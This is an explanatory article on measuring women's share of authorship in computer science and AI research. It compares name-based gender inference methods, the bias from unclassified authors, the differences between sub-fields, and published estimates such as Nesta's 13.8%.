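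The benchmark used the services as they were in December 2017, and at least one has since grown. Gender API had 1.9 million names in early 2018 and 6.1 million by the time of González-Salmón and colleagues' 2024 review. The gender-guesser package, which is free and open, has had no update since 2016. González-Salmón and colleagues describe a common pattern in which private services work fairly well but cannot be inspected, while open ones are smaller, centre on English-speaking countries and are often abandoned.

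The count of 223 million OpenAlex publications used a newer method, combining large language models with fixed rules to infer the gender of about 60 million authors. The models' error rates matter in the same way, because a model given only *Wei* in Latin letters has no more information than a list does.

### Authors without a label

Most studies report women's share of the authors whose gender they could classify and use it as the figure for the whole field. That figure is reliable only if women make up the same share of the unclassified authors.

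Suppose a study classifies 60% of a field's authors by gender, finds that 25% of those classified are women, and reports 25% as the field's figure. The classified women are 15% of all the field's authors. If women are 10% of the unclassified authors, they add 4 percentage points and the true share is 19%. If women are 40% of the unclassified authors, they add 16 points and the true share is 31%.

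That 12-point range is much wider than the error from mislabelling, and 60% coverage is realistic. Wang and colleagues classified 61.8% of authorships in computer science and about 50.4% across all fields. Huang and colleagues inferred a gender for under 40% of the scientists whose careers they rebuilt.

The figures in Wang and colleagues' paper also make it possible to see where the missing authors went:

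| Authorships in Semantic Scholar | Computer science | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 27.3 million | 407.2 million |
| With a usable first name | 24.1 million (88%) | 277.0 million (68%) |
| Classified, as a share of those with a usable first name | 70% | 74% |
| Classified, as a share of the total | 61.8% | 50.4% |

Computer science loses fewer authors than other fields because its records more often give full first names. But when a name is available, Gender API recognises it slightly less often than in science as a whole, which would fit a field with many East Asian authors. According to Wang and colleagues, a study of computer science by Sandra Mattauch and others left out every author with an East Asian name, which removed more than 35% of its data.

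The unclassified authors in computer science probably differ from those in other fields. In science as a whole, a large part of them are known only by their initials, many from older papers written when fewer scientists were women. In computer science, more of them are recent authors whose names the service could not interpret. The share of women in each group is unknown, so it is hard to say whether leaving these authors out makes the gap between fields look larger or smaller.

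The evidence is thinner still for psychology and linguistics. Wang and colleagues give coverage only for computer science and for all fields together, and their 19 fields do not include linguistics. Comparing computer science with psychology would require the share of authors classified by gender in each field, and ideally a hand check of a few hundred unclassified authors in each.

Coverage also varies within computer science. Misa (2024), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias within Computer Science*, studied papers from 13 special interest groups of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In 2000, the American list of baby names lacked the first names of 4.8% of authors in the simulation group, 25.7% in computer graphics and 34.9% in information retrieval (search). Misa takes a high percentage as a sign of more international authors. A study that dropped these names would cover almost all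 authors in simulation but only about two thirds in information retrieval.

### The dispute over the 1950s

Present-day name lists can give the wrong gender when researchers apply them to old papers, because some names have shifted from men to women. In 1900, 92% of American babies named Leslie were boys. By 1950 the name was almost evenly split, and since 2000 more than 96% have been girls. All three services that Misa tried labelled Leslie Valiant and Leslie Lamport, two male computer scientists who won the Turing Award, as women. Gender API put the probability at 92%, NamSor at 87% and Genderize at 77%.

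Misa examined American names from 1925 to 1975 and found that, on balance, they shifted towards use by women. Present-day name lists therefore misclassify more men as women than women as men, and so overstate the share of women in old papers.

Misa argues that this happened to Wang and colleagues. Using 11.8 million computer science papers from 1940 to November 2019, they estimated that women were 20% or more of authors in the 1950s. Two estimates based on DBLP are much lower. *The evolution of female authorship in computing research* (Cavero, Vela and colleagues, 2015) covered more than 1.5 million papers and 4 million authorships from 1936 to 2010, and Misa reports its figure for 1949 to 1954 as 1.8%. Misa's own figure for 1950 to 1954 was 1.7%.

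Other evidence also favours the low figures. Women earned fewer than 3% of American doctorates in computer science between 1966 and 1970, so a 20% share of authors more than a decade earlier would be surprising. Misa also had much better information about individuals, having used biographies, websites and other public sources to personally identify between 80% and 100% of a sample of 10,000 authors from DBLP. Misa describes the method in *Women's Participation in Computing* (2024), calls software such as Gender API "present biased", and estimates that Wang and colleagues' figure is about ten times too high.

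Changing names may not explain the whole difference. Averaging probabilities could also contribute. Suppose each name is scored from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to a woman, and the scores average 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men. If 2% of authors are women, the average is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116, or 11.6%, even if the likelier gender is correct for every author. Men's scores account for 9.8 of those 11.6 percentage points.

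Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are probably too pessimistic for early papers, though. Wang and colleagues report that Gender API's average confidence was around 95% for computer science authors between 1970 and 2000. If it was similar in the 1950s, women's names would score about 0.95 and men's about 0.05, and a true share of 2% would appear as 6.8%. Averaging could then explain a good part of the excess, but not a figure of 20%.

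Names like Leslie, which were once men's names and are now mostly women's, would have to account for the rest. If those names scored 0.9 and the other men's names 0.05, about one man in six would need such a name to bring the figure up to 20%. That seems too many, since most men in computing in the 1950s had names that are still men's names today.

Wang and colleagues dropped authors known only by initials, which could have overstated women's share if women were more likely than men to print their first names in full. But even if women were twice as likely to do so, a true share of 2% would have appeared as only 3.9%.

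Some of the difference may come from which papers each study counted. Cavero and colleagues and Misa used an index of computing journals and conferences. Wang and colleagues used Semantic Scholar's field labels, which come from Microsoft Academic, and the papers labelled as computer science in the 1950s may include work from other subjects that had more women. This cannot be the only cause, because Misa finds Wang and colleagues' 1950s figures for engineering and medicine unusually high too, which suggests a fault that affects every field. Nobody seems to have settled the question by checking the early authors in Wang and colleagues' data by hand.

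Misa instead looks up each name in the American list for the year the author was probably born. Since birth years are seldom known, Misa tested gaps of 20 to 50 years between birth and publication on four groups of authors whose genders were known. A gap of 30 years worked best in three of the four, so for a paper from 1970 the method uses the names of babies born in 1940. The list for 1941, the year Leslie Lamport was born, has 505 girls and 1,557 boys called Leslie, so the probability that a Leslie of that age is a woman is 0.24.

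With this method, women's share of authors in the 13 ACM groups rose from 3.6% in 1970 to 12.4% in 1980, 15.1% in 1990 and 17.3% in 2000. Misa hand-checked many names whose gender varies by country, such as Jean and Jan, but the method still relies on an American list, so it becomes less suitable as authors become more international.

Misa's earlier *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* uses membership lists, conference attendance and the records of six computer user groups from the 1950s to the 1990s, covering about 50,000 people, instead of publication data. Misa (2025), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering*, reports that these records, like the publication data, show women's participation growing through the 1960s and 1970s.

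### What survives of the trend

Wang and colleagues also found that women's share of computer science authorships had risen over the previous fifty years, and both sides agree on the direction. Their claim that computer science had relatively many women in the mid-twentieth century is much weaker, because it depends on the disputed years. They based their forecast that parity will not come this century on data from 1970 onwards, so it does not depend on those years.

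Wang and colleagues also saw growth slow in roughly the last five years before 2019. Averaging is unlikely to have caused this, because it would make growth look faster. Gender API's average confidence fell from about 95% before 2000 to about 90% after 2005, which they attribute to the growing number of East Asian authors. In a field where women are truly 20%, that fall alone would raise the averaged figure from 23% to 26%. The real rise since 2000 may therefore have been smaller than the one they measured.

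Wang and colleagues recognise that their figures for women's share may be too high for a related reason. Gender API's probabilities describe people in general, but most computer scientists are men. Suppose that half the general population are women, that a Taylor in that population has a 55% chance of being a woman, and that women are 20% of computer scientists. The chance that a Taylor who writes computer science papers is a woman is then only about 23%. Adjusting every name this way would lower women's share throughout the series, but it would require an estimate of that share beforehand, and a poor estimate would affect the result.

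Wang and colleagues processed all 19 fields in the same way, so their data are good evidence that computer science has recently been among the fields with the smallest shares of women. The data are weaker evidence of the exact share in any year, and poor evidence about the 1950s.

### Objections to inferring gender at all

González-Salmón and colleagues point out that a name may indicate how others perceive a person's gender, but not the person's legal gender or own sense of it. Even a perfect list of names would have this limitation. Wang and colleagues accept this and describe their results as estimates of perceived gender. Some studies use photographs instead of names, or to check them, but a photograph also shows only how others perceive the person's gender.

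Santamaría and Mihaljević add that a method with only two gender categories further marginalizes non-binary people. They also consider it offensive in itself to assign people to categories without asking them.

The few counts that include non-binary people give small numbers. The Computing Research Association's survey of North American departments for 2022 reported that 0% to 0.2% of degrees went to people of non-binary or other genders, depending on degree level. Misa describes a study by Vasilica Moldovan and Simona Motogna that identified committee members of three software engineering conferences by hand for 2019 to 2023 and found that 0.4% to 1.2% were non-binary. These figures may be underestimates, since some people do not make their gender public. But at these levels, leaving non-binary people out would change women's share of a field by about one point at most, far less than unclassified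 names can, so the objection is mainly about how the method treats people.

Misa acknowledges that some readers may be uncomfortable with data that recognise only women and men, but defends using such data carefully because gender bias in computing is a pressing public issue. Misa adds that some authors do not want to be identifiable by gender. Authors who published under initials can choose to add a first name to their ACM digital library profile years later, which helps researchers classify them.

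Santamaría and Mihaljević prefer asking people their gender to inferring it from their names, both for accuracy and on ethical grounds. They would have liked to test the five services on names whose owners had stated their own gender, but knew of no open collection of such names. González-Salmón and colleagues mention a proposal for each journal to keep a database of authors' self-declared gender. This could work for new papers, but not for historical ones, whose authors may be dead or impossible to reach.

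Self-report also has missing data. González-Salmón and colleagues describe it as the least complete approach and the one that takes the most work. A survey that gets answers from 60% of a field's authors is as uncertain as a name list with the same coverage. If 25% of the respondents are women, the true share could be 19% or 31%, depending on who did not answer.

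## Differences between sub-fields of computer science

The share of women varies about as much between sub-fields of computer science as it does between whole sciences. In computer security, for example, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) covers the human side, such as whether people notice fake websites or understand what an app may do on their phone. Financial Cryptography and Data Security covers payment systems, digital currencies and the mathematics that protects them. Chen and Yan (2025), in *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines*, counted everyone who had published at either conference up to 2023. Women were 34.7% of the 1,069 SOUPS authors and 12.75% of the 1,373 Financial Cryptography authors.

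That 22-point gap is wider than the 18-point gap between psychology and computer science in Huang and colleagues' count of finished careers, but narrower than the 31-point gap in the British research assessment. The 22-point gap is also growing. Women were 45.8% of SOUPS authors in 2023, while their share at Financial Cryptography has been below 20% every year since the conference began in 1997.

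Chen and Yan knew the actual gender of the SOUPS authors, but for Financial Cryptography they used a classifier built from 36 public name lists. It labelled 85% of the names, and they checked the rest by hand. When they tried the classifier on SOUPS authors, about 98% of its labels were right. Errors at that rate would understate the male share at Financial Cryptography by less than two percentage points, so they cannot have produced the gap between the conferences.

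### Seven areas in one year

*Underrepresentation of women in computer systems research* (Frachtenberg and Kaner, 2022) offers the best comparison across computer science, because all the papers it covers are from a single year, 2017, and it relies much less on names to identify gender than most studies do. It focuses on computer systems, such as operating systems, processors, networks and data storage. For 53 systems conferences, Frachtenberg and Kaner searched the web for a page about each researcher and identified gender from a pronoun or, failing that, a photograph, which worked for 95% of people.

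They then added 19 leading conferences in other areas. For these, they accepted Genderize's gender label when it was at least 90% confident and looked up the remaining authors by hand. The table counts authorships.

| Sub-field, 2017 conferences | Authorships by women | Authorships with a known gender | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing education | 193 | 457 | 42% |
| Human-computer interaction | 1,069 | 4,066 | 26% |
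| Knowledge systems | 181 | 969 | 19% |
| Software engineering and programming languages | 132 | 961 | 14% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1,055 | 8,908 | 12% |
| Computer systems | 992 | 9,673 | 10% |
| Theory and algorithms | 103 | 1,241 | 8% |

Women's share of authorships is 34 percentage points higher in computing education than in theory. The gap is larger between the conferences SIGCSE and STOC. Women had 44% of the authorships at SIGCSE, the main conference on computing education, and 4.5% at STOC, a leading theory conference, which amounted to 13 women.

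The figure for systems is the best supported in the table. Counting each person once changes it only from 10.3% to 10.8%. Frachtenberg and Kaner also compared their gender labels with the answers of 918 authors who had stated their own gender in a survey, and found no disagreements. In *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences*, which used self-reported gender, women made up 10.5% of those who answered.

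Women are much better represented among reviewers, holding 18% of the places on the committees that reviewed the systems papers. Frachtenberg and Kaner think that conference organisers deliberately invite more women, and point out that the women on these committees had fewer highly cited papers than the men and served on more committees each. Treating reviewers as a sample of the field would overestimate the share of women by about 75%.

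Three of the 53 systems conferences deal with databases, which do not have their own row. Women had 34 of 364 authorships (9%) at SIGMOD, 28 of 213 (13%) at CIDR and 16 of 96 (17%) at PODS. Across the three, women's share was 12%, slightly higher than in systems as a whole.

Other methods give similar figures for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. *Voices of Her* (2023) counts people by the areas they list on their Google Scholar profiles, and women are 22% of those who list human-computer interaction.

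### Software engineering and the swings at ICSE

Software engineering has the longest series for a single conference. Misa counted 6,102 authors at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) from 1976 to 2010, with each person counted once per meeting. As in the study of ACM groups, Misa used the American name list from thirty years earlier, and about a quarter of the names were not in it. Women's share rose from under 10% to more than 20% over the period.

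Women's share of authors did not rise steadily. Between 1982 and 1994 it varied widely from one meeting to the next, and Misa noticed that the low figures came from meetings in the United States and Britain. Women were 9.6% to 12.8% of authors at the five American meetings and the one in London, and 12.5% to 22.7% at the five held elsewhere (Tokyo, Singapore, Nice, Melbourne and Sorrento). A rank test found a probability of less than 1 in 100 that such a split would occur by chance. Misa concludes that women faced barriers at the American and British meetings. Men held all the leading posts at both groups of meetings, so the organisers' gender does not explain the difference, and too few records survive to show how the organisers chose papers.

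This conclusion is uncertain, partly because Misa seems to have grouped the meetings after seeing the pattern, which makes the test less strict than it looks. The samples are also small. If a meeting had 100 authors with classifiable names and women's true share was 15%, chance alone could put the measured share between about 8% and 22%.

The American name list is another problem, because it is probably least reliable for the meetings with high estimates of women's share. More than 40% of the names at the 1982 Tokyo meeting were missing from it. At Nice and Sorrento, any French man named Jean or Italian man named Andrea would probably have been counted as a woman, since Misa does not describe checking such names by hand for ICSE. Such errors could explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain the result for Melbourne.

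Later swings in women's share were smaller, but it still went from 16.7% in 2001 to 20.2% in 2002, 23.8% in 2003, 17.4% in 2004 and 21.8% in 2005. These swings make a single year of one conference a poor guide to a sub-field. Misa credits the 2003 peak to Lori Clarke, the first woman to chair the conference. But women regularly held leading posts in the years that followed, and Misa found no significant effect for 2003 to 2010 as a whole.

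Other estimates for software engineering are similar. *A Bibliometric Study of Asia Pacific Software Engineering Conference* (2016) used Genderize to estimate that women were between 18% and 27% of authors at one regional conference from 2010 to 2015. It also cites a count of 21% across 11 software engineering conferences from 2000 to 2015. Frachtenberg and Kaner's 14% is lower, probably in part because it combines software engineering with programming languages, which has very few women in the one study that separates the two.

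### Nine sub-fields, eleven sub-fields and seven areas

Hand-checked conferences cover only a small part of computer science. Larger counts take their papers from a database and rely on its sub-field labels. In *Computer Science Communities*, Cheong, Leins and Coghlan (2021) requested 20,000 records from 1969 to 2020 for each of nine sub-fields from Microsoft Academic. After removing duplicates, they had 503,318 authorships, and they inferred gender from first names with gender-guesser and then Genderize.

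Women had between 10% and 20% of the authorships, or about one for every five by men, in six of the nine sub-fields: AI, theoretical computer science, security, computer vision, machine learning and computer architecture. They had between 20% and 30%, or about one for every three by men, in human-computer interaction, information systems and natural language processing.

These ratios are rough. Cheong and colleagues used whatever records the database returned by default, so the papers are not a random sample, and they pooled fifty years of papers. They counted a paper with two labels only under the label that comes first in the alphabet, so a paper on both AI and machine learning went to AI. A single label can also combine conferences with very different ratios. Security has five men per woman overall, but of the two conferences that Chen and Yan studied, Financial Cryptography has almost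 seven and SOUPS has fewer than two.

*Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) takes its range of 15% to 30% for computer science as a whole from earlier work, including Frachtenberg and Kaner, who took the same range from older studies. Frachtenberg and Kaner's own total for all the 2017 conferences was 14%, just below that range.

A supplement to the 2026 paper contains new data on sub-fields. It sorts 394,432 conference and journal papers, almost all from 1990 to 2023, by the gender of their first and last authors, which Gender API inferred from names. The shares below are calculated from its counts.

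| Sub-field (OpenAlex label) | Women among first authors | Women among last authors |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science applications | 30.7% | 25.2% |
| Human-computer interaction | 27.2% | 21.9% |
| Information systems | 19.7% | 15.6% |
| Software | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 15.5% | 13.2% |
| Computer vision and pattern recognition | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Signal processing | 13.9% | 10.2% |
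| Computational theory and mathematics | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Networks and communications | 12.6% | 9.7% |
| Hardware and architecture | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Computer graphics and computer-aided design | 7.7% | 6.5% |

Women's share is lower among last authors in every row, and the order of the sub-fields is almost the same in both columns. The main weakness of the data is the loss of Chinese authors, whose names Gender API could rarely classify. They were 16.2% of the authors with a known country but only 1.8% of those who also had a gender label. The loss probably affects some sub-fields more than others.

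*A Geo-Gender Study of Indexed Computer Science Research Publications* (Vela, Cavero and colleagues, 2021) divided about 1.5 million authorships in computer science journals among seven areas and found no significant differences in women's representation between them. Cybernetics and software engineering had the most women and hardware the fewest.

Their method would hide most of any differences between the sub-fields. They sorted journals rather than papers into seven areas, and a journal can belong to several. The 497 journals fill 668 places, so many papers count in two or three areas. They could also classify only 64% of the authorships, and they left out conferences, where the contrasts in the 2017 data are strongest. Their result gives more reason to distrust sub-field figures from journals than to believe that the sub-fields are alike.

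### Computational biology, between two parents

Computational biology uses computer methods to study living things and draws its researchers from both biology and computer science. Bonham and Stefan (2017), in *Women are underrepresented in computational biology*, compared it with each of these fields separately because no single database covered all three well. Both comparisons used gender probabilities from Gender API.

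One study of PubMed papers from 1997 to 2014 found that women were 37.6% of first authors in biology and 31.6% in computational biology. Among last authors, women were 24.5% in biology and 20.7% in computational biology. The biology papers include the computational ones, which make up about a fifth of them. Excluding those would raise women's share of first authors in biology to about 39% and widen the gap between the two fields from six percentage points to between seven and eight.

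The second comparison used preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Women were 18.4% of first authors in the quantitative biology section of the preprint server arXiv and 15.7% in its computer science section. Women's share of last authors did not differ significantly between the two sections.

Women's share of authors in computational biology is lower than in biology on PubMed and higher than in computer science on arXiv. These results can't be combined into a single ranking, because women's share of first authors in roughly the same field is 31.6% on PubMed and 18.4% on arXiv. Some of this 13-point gap reflects a real difference in who writes the papers, since quantitative biology on arXiv attracts more physicists and mathematicians, and only some of its papers count as computational biology in PubMed.

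*The illusion of meritocracy* (Cepeda Dean, Rego and Berná, 2026), an opinion article on bioinformatics, cites Bonham and Stefan to claim that the field is closer to computer science than to biology in its share of women. The preprints support this, because the gap with computer science is under three points. The PubMed figures are inconclusive. Computational biology's 31.6% is six points below biology, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 17 points above computer science, where estimates usually range from 15% to 30%. The article also reports that women's share of authors barely passed 35% between 2005 and 2017, a level that few parts of computer science reach.

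Bonham and Stefan tested their method on 2,155 medical authors whose gender was already known. It estimated that 37.3% were women, and the true figure was 36.0%. This supports using the method on PubMed but is weaker evidence for its accuracy on the preprints, where the mix of names is different.

### People, machines and the exceptions

The figures suggest that areas concerned with people have more women than areas concerned with machines or mathematics. Education and human-computer interaction are at the top of the 2017 table, and systems and theory are at the bottom. Hardware is near the bottom of every count that lists it. Two security conferences, SOUPS and Financial Cryptography, also fit the pattern. The figures don't show whether women's interests explain it.

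*Gender Representation in Brazilian Computer Science Conferences* (Dal Pizzol, Barbosa and Musse, 2022) applied one method to 23,573 authorships at 13 conferences from 1999 to 2021. It inferred gender from names, partly using Brazilian census data. The paper's percentages include authors with no gender label in the total. Without them, as in the other studies here, women had 46% of the authorships in human-computer interaction, 40% in software quality, 30% in databases, 28% in software engineering, 16% in formal methods, 14% in computer games, 8% in circuit design and 6% in programming languages.

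The pattern holds only for the sub-fields at the two ends of the range. Games are made for people, yet the games conference has a smaller share of women than formal methods, which uses mathematical proof to show that software is correct. Database research is hardly more concerned with people than programming language research, yet its share of women is five times as high. The database figure is weak, since it comes from only 109 of the conference's 680 papers, and the programming languages figure, from 112 papers, is not much better.

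Computer graphics and the database conference PODS are also exceptions. Graphics has the lowest share of women of the eleven sub-fields in the table, below hardware and theory, though much of its work goes into films, games and design. PODS, the most mathematical of the 2017 database conferences, had the highest share of women among them, but this may be chance, because it had only 96 authorships.

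Sub-fields are also easy to fit to the pattern after the fact. Software engineering can be classed as being about machines, because of the code, or about people, because of the teams and customers, so it can fit whether its share of women is low or high. A fair test would require rating each sub-field as more about people or machines before seeing its share of women. Country also matters. Women's share in human-computer interaction is 20 percentage points higher in the Brazilian conferences than in the international ones of 2017, a larger difference than the one between human-computer interaction and theory in the 2017 data.

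### How the mix moves the total

Women's share of authorships in computer science as a whole is an average of their shares in the sub-fields, weighted by size. If sub-field *i* supplies a fraction *wᵢ* of the authorships and women have a share *sᵢ* of them, the overall share is the sum of *wᵢsᵢ*. A database that holds proportionally more of one sub-field can therefore give a different overall share even if every *sᵢ* is correct.

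The 2017 counts show how large the effect can be. Each row of the next table uses the same seven shares.

| Sub-fields in the count | Share of women |
|---|---|
| All seven | 14% |
| All except systems | 16% |
| All except systems and AI | 22% |
| All except education and human-computer interaction | 11% |
| All seven, with equal weight | 19% |

The overall share of women ranges from 11% to 22%, even though the people are the same. Much of the usual range of 15% to 30% could therefore come from the choice of conferences and journals.

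A change in the mix of sub-fields can also distort a trend. Suppose a database has equal numbers of authorships in human-computer interaction, where women have 26%, and in AI, where they have 12%. Women's overall share is 19%. Some years later their share has risen by two points in each sub-field, to 28% and 14%, but AI has grown to 70% of the database. Their overall share has therefore fallen to 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 28% = 18.2%, despite the rise in both sub-fields. This effect could partly explain the slower growth that Wang and colleagues saw just before 2019, when AI was expanding fast.

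The mix of sub-fields probably affects the overall estimate less in very large databases, because no single conference weighs much. For example, *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* started with 3.7 million papers and kept about a tenth of them, which raised AI's share of the papers from 12.8% to 16.5% and changed the shares of other sub-fields too. Women are 16.6% of first authors in the final sample. With the original mix of sub-fields and the share of women within each unchanged, they would be 16.9%.

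Which papers count as computer science matters more. About 42% of the papers the team kept were published in computer science conferences and journals, but OpenAlex assigns their topics to other fields. Women are 18.7% of first authors on those papers and 15.1% on the rest, so counting by topic lowers the share by 1.5 points compared with counting by place of publication. With either count, computer science is well below psychology, where the lowest share of women among authors in any of the large counts is 33%. Even the mix of 2017 conferences that gives the highest share of women reaches only 22%.

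## Women among the authors of AI research

In *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (2019), the British innovation foundation Nesta estimated that women made up 13.8% of AI paper authors on the preprint server arXiv. This is the most widely quoted figure for women in AI. Other counts of AI authors range from 12% to 27%, mainly because the studies define AI papers differently. Broader definitions tend to include more women.

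### How Nesta got 13.8%

Nesta collected arXiv's papers in March 2019 and kept 1.37 million after removing withdrawn papers and those with missing or very short abstracts. To find the AI papers, it expanded four terms (artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning and data science) into about 2,250 keywords, using software that learns which words occur in similar contexts. It counted any paper with at least one keyword in its abstract as AI, which gave 74,407 papers. In a sample that Nesta checked by hand, 96% were about AI, but the method missed about a quarter of the papers in arXiv's own machine learning category.

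Nesta then sent the authors' full names to Gender API and dropped initials, gender labels with less than 80% confidence, and papers on which fewer than half of the authors had a label. Across arXiv, 480,000 of 772,000 names (62%) received a label. Women were 13.83% of the labeled AI authors. If 62% of AI authors were also labeled and women were 25% of the unlabeled ones, their true share would be about 18%.

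Using the same method, Nesta found that women were 15.51% of authors on all other arXiv papers, 1.7 points more than in AI. That comparison group is made up largely of physicists, because arXiv's biggest subjects are astrophysics, particle physics and the physics of materials. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how AI compares with science in general or with the rest of computer science.

Women make up a smaller share of authors in AI than in other fields, but 25.4% of AI papers had at least one woman author, compared with 21.0% of other papers. Nesta suggests that a few papers in fields such as astrophysics have very long author lists that include many women, which raises women's share of authors outside AI but hardly affects the number of papers with a woman author.

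Nesta also reported that women's share of AI authors grew between 2005 and 2009 and then stalled or fell, while it rose steadily in the rest of arXiv. Juan Mateos-Garcia, one of the study's authors, told Times Higher Education (*Gender equality in AI research going backwards, study finds*) that the balance had been better twenty years earlier. The comparison is more cautious in the study itself, because its samples for the 1990s are small. The later decline is also small, since the yearly share was about 14% at its highest points, according to Times Higher Education, and 12% in 2015, according to *AI's Gender Imbalance*.

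These yearly figures are hard to reconcile with an overall share of 13.83%, since most of the AI papers date from after 2010, when the share was below its peak. The difference may arise because a yearly count includes a person in every year they publish, while an overall count may include them only once. Women tend to have shorter publishing careers, so they would make up a larger share of an overall count.

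### What happens when people quote it

Nesta's press release described the 15.5% as the figure for "STEM subjects", but it is far too low for STEM as a whole. Women were 40.2% of the European scientists in Scopus who published in 2023, a count that includes medicine. The press release also said that numbers had been decreasing for ten years, although the number of women writing AI papers must have grown with the field, and only their share had stalled or slipped.

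In *AI Research Suffering Gender Diversity Crisis*, MacRae copied the "STEM subjects" comparison and wrote that less than 14% of AI researchers are women, although the figure is for authors. In *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, a summary by the study's lead author, Stathoulopoulos (2019) mistakenly gave 13.83% as women's share of "authors in arXiv", omitting the word AI. Nearly all of arXiv is outside AI, so the true figure for the whole server would be close to 15.5%.

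The University of Manchester's *The AI Thesis Network* (2025) cites Nesta's study in support of its findings on doctoral theses. Nesta's analysis stops at the end of 2018, when the field was much smaller than it is today. The 13.8% figure should always be given with its date and the word arXiv.

### Authors at AI conferences

Element AI (2019), a Canadian AI company, counted the authors at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018 and found that 18% were women. Its report the year before gave 12%, but covered only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three best-known machine learning conferences. The rise therefore comes mostly or entirely from adding 18 conferences. Frachtenberg and Kaner also found that women held 12% of authorships at AI conferences in 2017, so the lower figure is well supported for that year. These conferences have grown several times over since then, so neither figure is reliable for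 their authors today.

Element AI found that 18% of authors were women, but VentureBeat (2019) reported that 18% of papers had female authors. If teams of four form at random and women are 18% of authors, about 55% of papers have at least one woman. For only 18% of papers to have one, women would have to be about 5% of authors.

Element AI's 18% and Nesta's 13.8% cover different papers, but part of the difference probably also comes from inferring gender from names. Element AI found that women were 23% of authors in Singapore, one of the highest shares of any country, while Nesta found that only 16% of AI papers from Singapore had any woman author, one of the lowest. Women's average share of a paper's authors cannot be higher than the proportion of papers with a woman author, so the two results can hardly both be right. Many authors in Singapore have Chinese names, which services that infer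 gender from names handle badly. Nesta's rules would leave out many of these authors, and a looser rule would wrongly label some of the men as women.

### Broader and newer counts

Counts that include fields beyond computer science find about twice the share of women that Nesta found. *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (2021) searched Scopus for the phrases "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning" and found 39,679 publications from 2000 to 2019. Women were 30,448 of their 114,371 authors, or 26.6%. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) gives the same percentage, but from the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports a hand check of 1,000 authors, in which the gender labels were right for 94% of women and 98% of men. Errors of that size barely change a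 share of 27%.

The years overlap heavily with Nesta's, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference between the estimates. The mix of fields is a better explanation. Scopus indexes journals in medicine and many other subjects where researchers apply machine learning to their own problems, and arXiv has much less of this work. Nesta's own data support this explanation, since 35% of the AI papers in biology had a woman author in 2018, compared with about 25% in machine learning.

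*Artificially Inequitable?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also uses Scopus and reports that one in four researchers publishing on AI in 2022 was a woman. Elsevier's figures from the same database were 41% for all fields and 20% to 29% for mathematics, engineering and computer science. The share of women in AI was therefore about 16 points below the share in all fields, and well within the range for those three.

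The article also includes a count by paper, in which about 45% of AI publications had at least one woman author and almost 90% had at least one man. Men alone wrote 55% and women alone wrote 11%. The OECD has repeated that men contributed to about 90% of AI publications. Readers could easily take this to mean that women are 10% of AI authors, but they are 25% in the same data.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the newest figures, which are for 2025. They use data from Zeki, a company that identifies people from their published research, datasets and AI models. Women were 27.7% of AI authors and inventors in the United States, 27.4% in Britain and 28.0% in India. Across the 21 countries, the share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. The average, weighted by each country's number of authors and inventors, is about 26.5%, but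 the United States accounts for 42% of the total and the data leave out China.

Stanford HAI found that women's share of AI authors had been flat in almost every country since 2010. The OECD article reports that a rising number of papers have at least one woman author. Together, these findings suggest that teams have grown larger.

*Voices of Her* found that women were 18.0% of the AI researchers with Google Scholar profiles whose gender was classified. Their share was 13% in robotics and 27% in language processing. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) found a lower share in language processing, 22.2%.

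| Count | Whom it covers | Years | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frachtenberg and Kaner | Authorships at AI conferences | 2017 | 12% |
| Nesta | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | To 2018 | 13.8% |
| Element AI | Authors at 21 AI conferences | 2018 | 18% |
| *Voices of Her* | AI researchers on Google Scholar | Profiles, by 2023 | 18.0% |
| *Artificially Inequitable?* | Authors of AI papers in Scopus | 2022 | 25% |
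| *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* | Authors of AI papers in Scopus | 2000–2019 | 26.6% |
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors in 21 countries | 2025 | About 26.5% |

The only series here that runs up to 2025 is flat, and Scopus already gave 26.6% for a period that ended in 2019. The table's figures of 12% for 2017 and 26.5% for 2025 therefore don't show a rise.

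### A Brazilian conference, year by year

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, covered all 1,066 papers accepted from 2015 to 2025 by the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems (BRACIS), Brazil's main AI conference. They used a large language model to infer gender from first names and could not classify about 4% of the names. Women were 13.9% of the remaining first authors. This nearly equals Nesta's figure, but only by coincidence, since Nesta counted all authors worldwide.

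Women's yearly share at BRACIS was 8.2% in 2022, 21.8% in 2023 and 10.6% in 2025. An average edition had 97 papers, so one paper moves the share by about a percentage point. If women's true share had been 14% every year, chance alone would put most years between 7% and 21%. The authors also change a great deal from year to year, and 80.5% appeared at only one edition. Almeida and colleagues found no clear trend among first authors, and the low figure for 2025 is not good evidence of a decline.

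Women averaged 25.7% of last authors at BRACIS and had a larger share of last authors than of first authors in every edition, the reverse of the usual pattern in computer science. Since last authors in Brazil are often the students' advisers, women have been better represented among advisers than among students. This advantage is shrinking, because women's share of last authors has fallen steeply while their share of first authors has not changed. Women were over 30% of last authors from 2015 to 2017, under 25% in every edition since, and 18.9% in 2025. The trend a study finds in women's share of Brazilian AI research therefore depends on which author position it counts.

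### British doctoral theses

Doctoral theses show who is entering the field. The University of Manchester team identified AI theses in records of British theses from 2000 to 2020 in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine, and inferred each author's gender from their name. Men outnumbered women among both the AI theses and the others, and the gap widened more in AI.

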